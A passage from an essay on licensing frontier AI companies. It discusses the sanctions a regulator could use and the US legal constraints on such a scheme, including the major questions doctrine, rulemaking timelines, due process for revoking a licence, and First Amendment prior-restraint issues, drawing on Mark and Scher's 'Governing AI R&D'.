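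Regulators therefore need penalties they would be willing to use. They could stop new training runs, block the next release, limit sign-ups or put an outside monitor at the company while existing customers kept their service. The FAA did something similar when it limited production of the Boeing 737 MAX instead of closing the factory.

The regulator could also make a licence easier to revoke by requiring operators of essential services to test a second AI supplier in advance, and requiring the developer to have a plan for moving its customers to other suppliers. These preparations would help when a company had persistently neglected safety and officials could allow several months for the change, but much less if a model suddenly became dangerous.

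### Legal limits in the United States

An American regulator would also have to defend its decisions in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal challenges that AI rules might face. It concentrates on government approval of models, but much of its analysis also applies to licensing companies.

They conclude that no existing agency has the power to run a general licensing system for frontier AI, so Congress would have to grant it. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its powers. A law that mentioned only dangerous models might therefore leave it unclear whether officials could refuse a company a licence because of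 its staffing or management.

The agency would then need rules that courts would not find arbitrary, so it would have to base them on evidence and apply them consistently. It would struggle to defend a minimum of 60 safety staff, because nobody has shown that 60 is enough or that 40 is too few. A requirement that developers find planted faults would be easier to justify.

Making the rules could also take longer than training a model. An important rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review before publication, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to another 90 days in a final review. That adds up to as many as 240 days, not counting drafting or answering comments. Mark and Scher count up to 208 days for approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies or people, but the steps they list total 268 days if the last 60-day review is included. They want Congress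 to exempt AI licensing from most of these procedures. This would save months, but outside experts would lose a chance to point out a badly designed test.

Due process limits how the agency could take a licence away. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. Mark and Scher expect that an AI company would usually be entitled to a hearing before losing its licence. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. They have allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies, for instance to seize diseased food, so a regulator could probably suspend a licence immediately if a model posed an imminent danger.

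Mark and Scher also suggest licences that lapse unless the company renews them in time. They rely on a case about a lecturer whose one-year university contract ended. The Supreme Court held that the lecturer had no right to a hearing, because nothing in the contract promised a second year. This reasoning may help an AI regulator less, since under the Administrative Procedure Act a company that applies for renewal on time generally keeps its licence until the agency decides. Change control may be legally safer. If the law gave a developer no right to start a much larger training run until the regulator agreed, officials could hold the run back without taking away anything the company already had.

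Free speech is the least settled of the three limits. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. The amendment probably also protects text that people produce with a model. A court might therefore treat a licence for releasing models as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Such a scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify each refusal. An unpublished framework would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards if the government made it compulsory.

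The burden of proof could cause a deeper conflict, because a safety case requires the developer to show that its system is safe, while the prior restraint rules would require the government to show why it should refuse a licence. Mark and Scher note that courts do not require the prior restraint safeguards when a rule is content-neutral and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. A test of staffing, security and the power to stop a release would probably be less exposed to a free speech challenge than a test of the model's answers, because officials could refuse a licence without judging anything the model had written.
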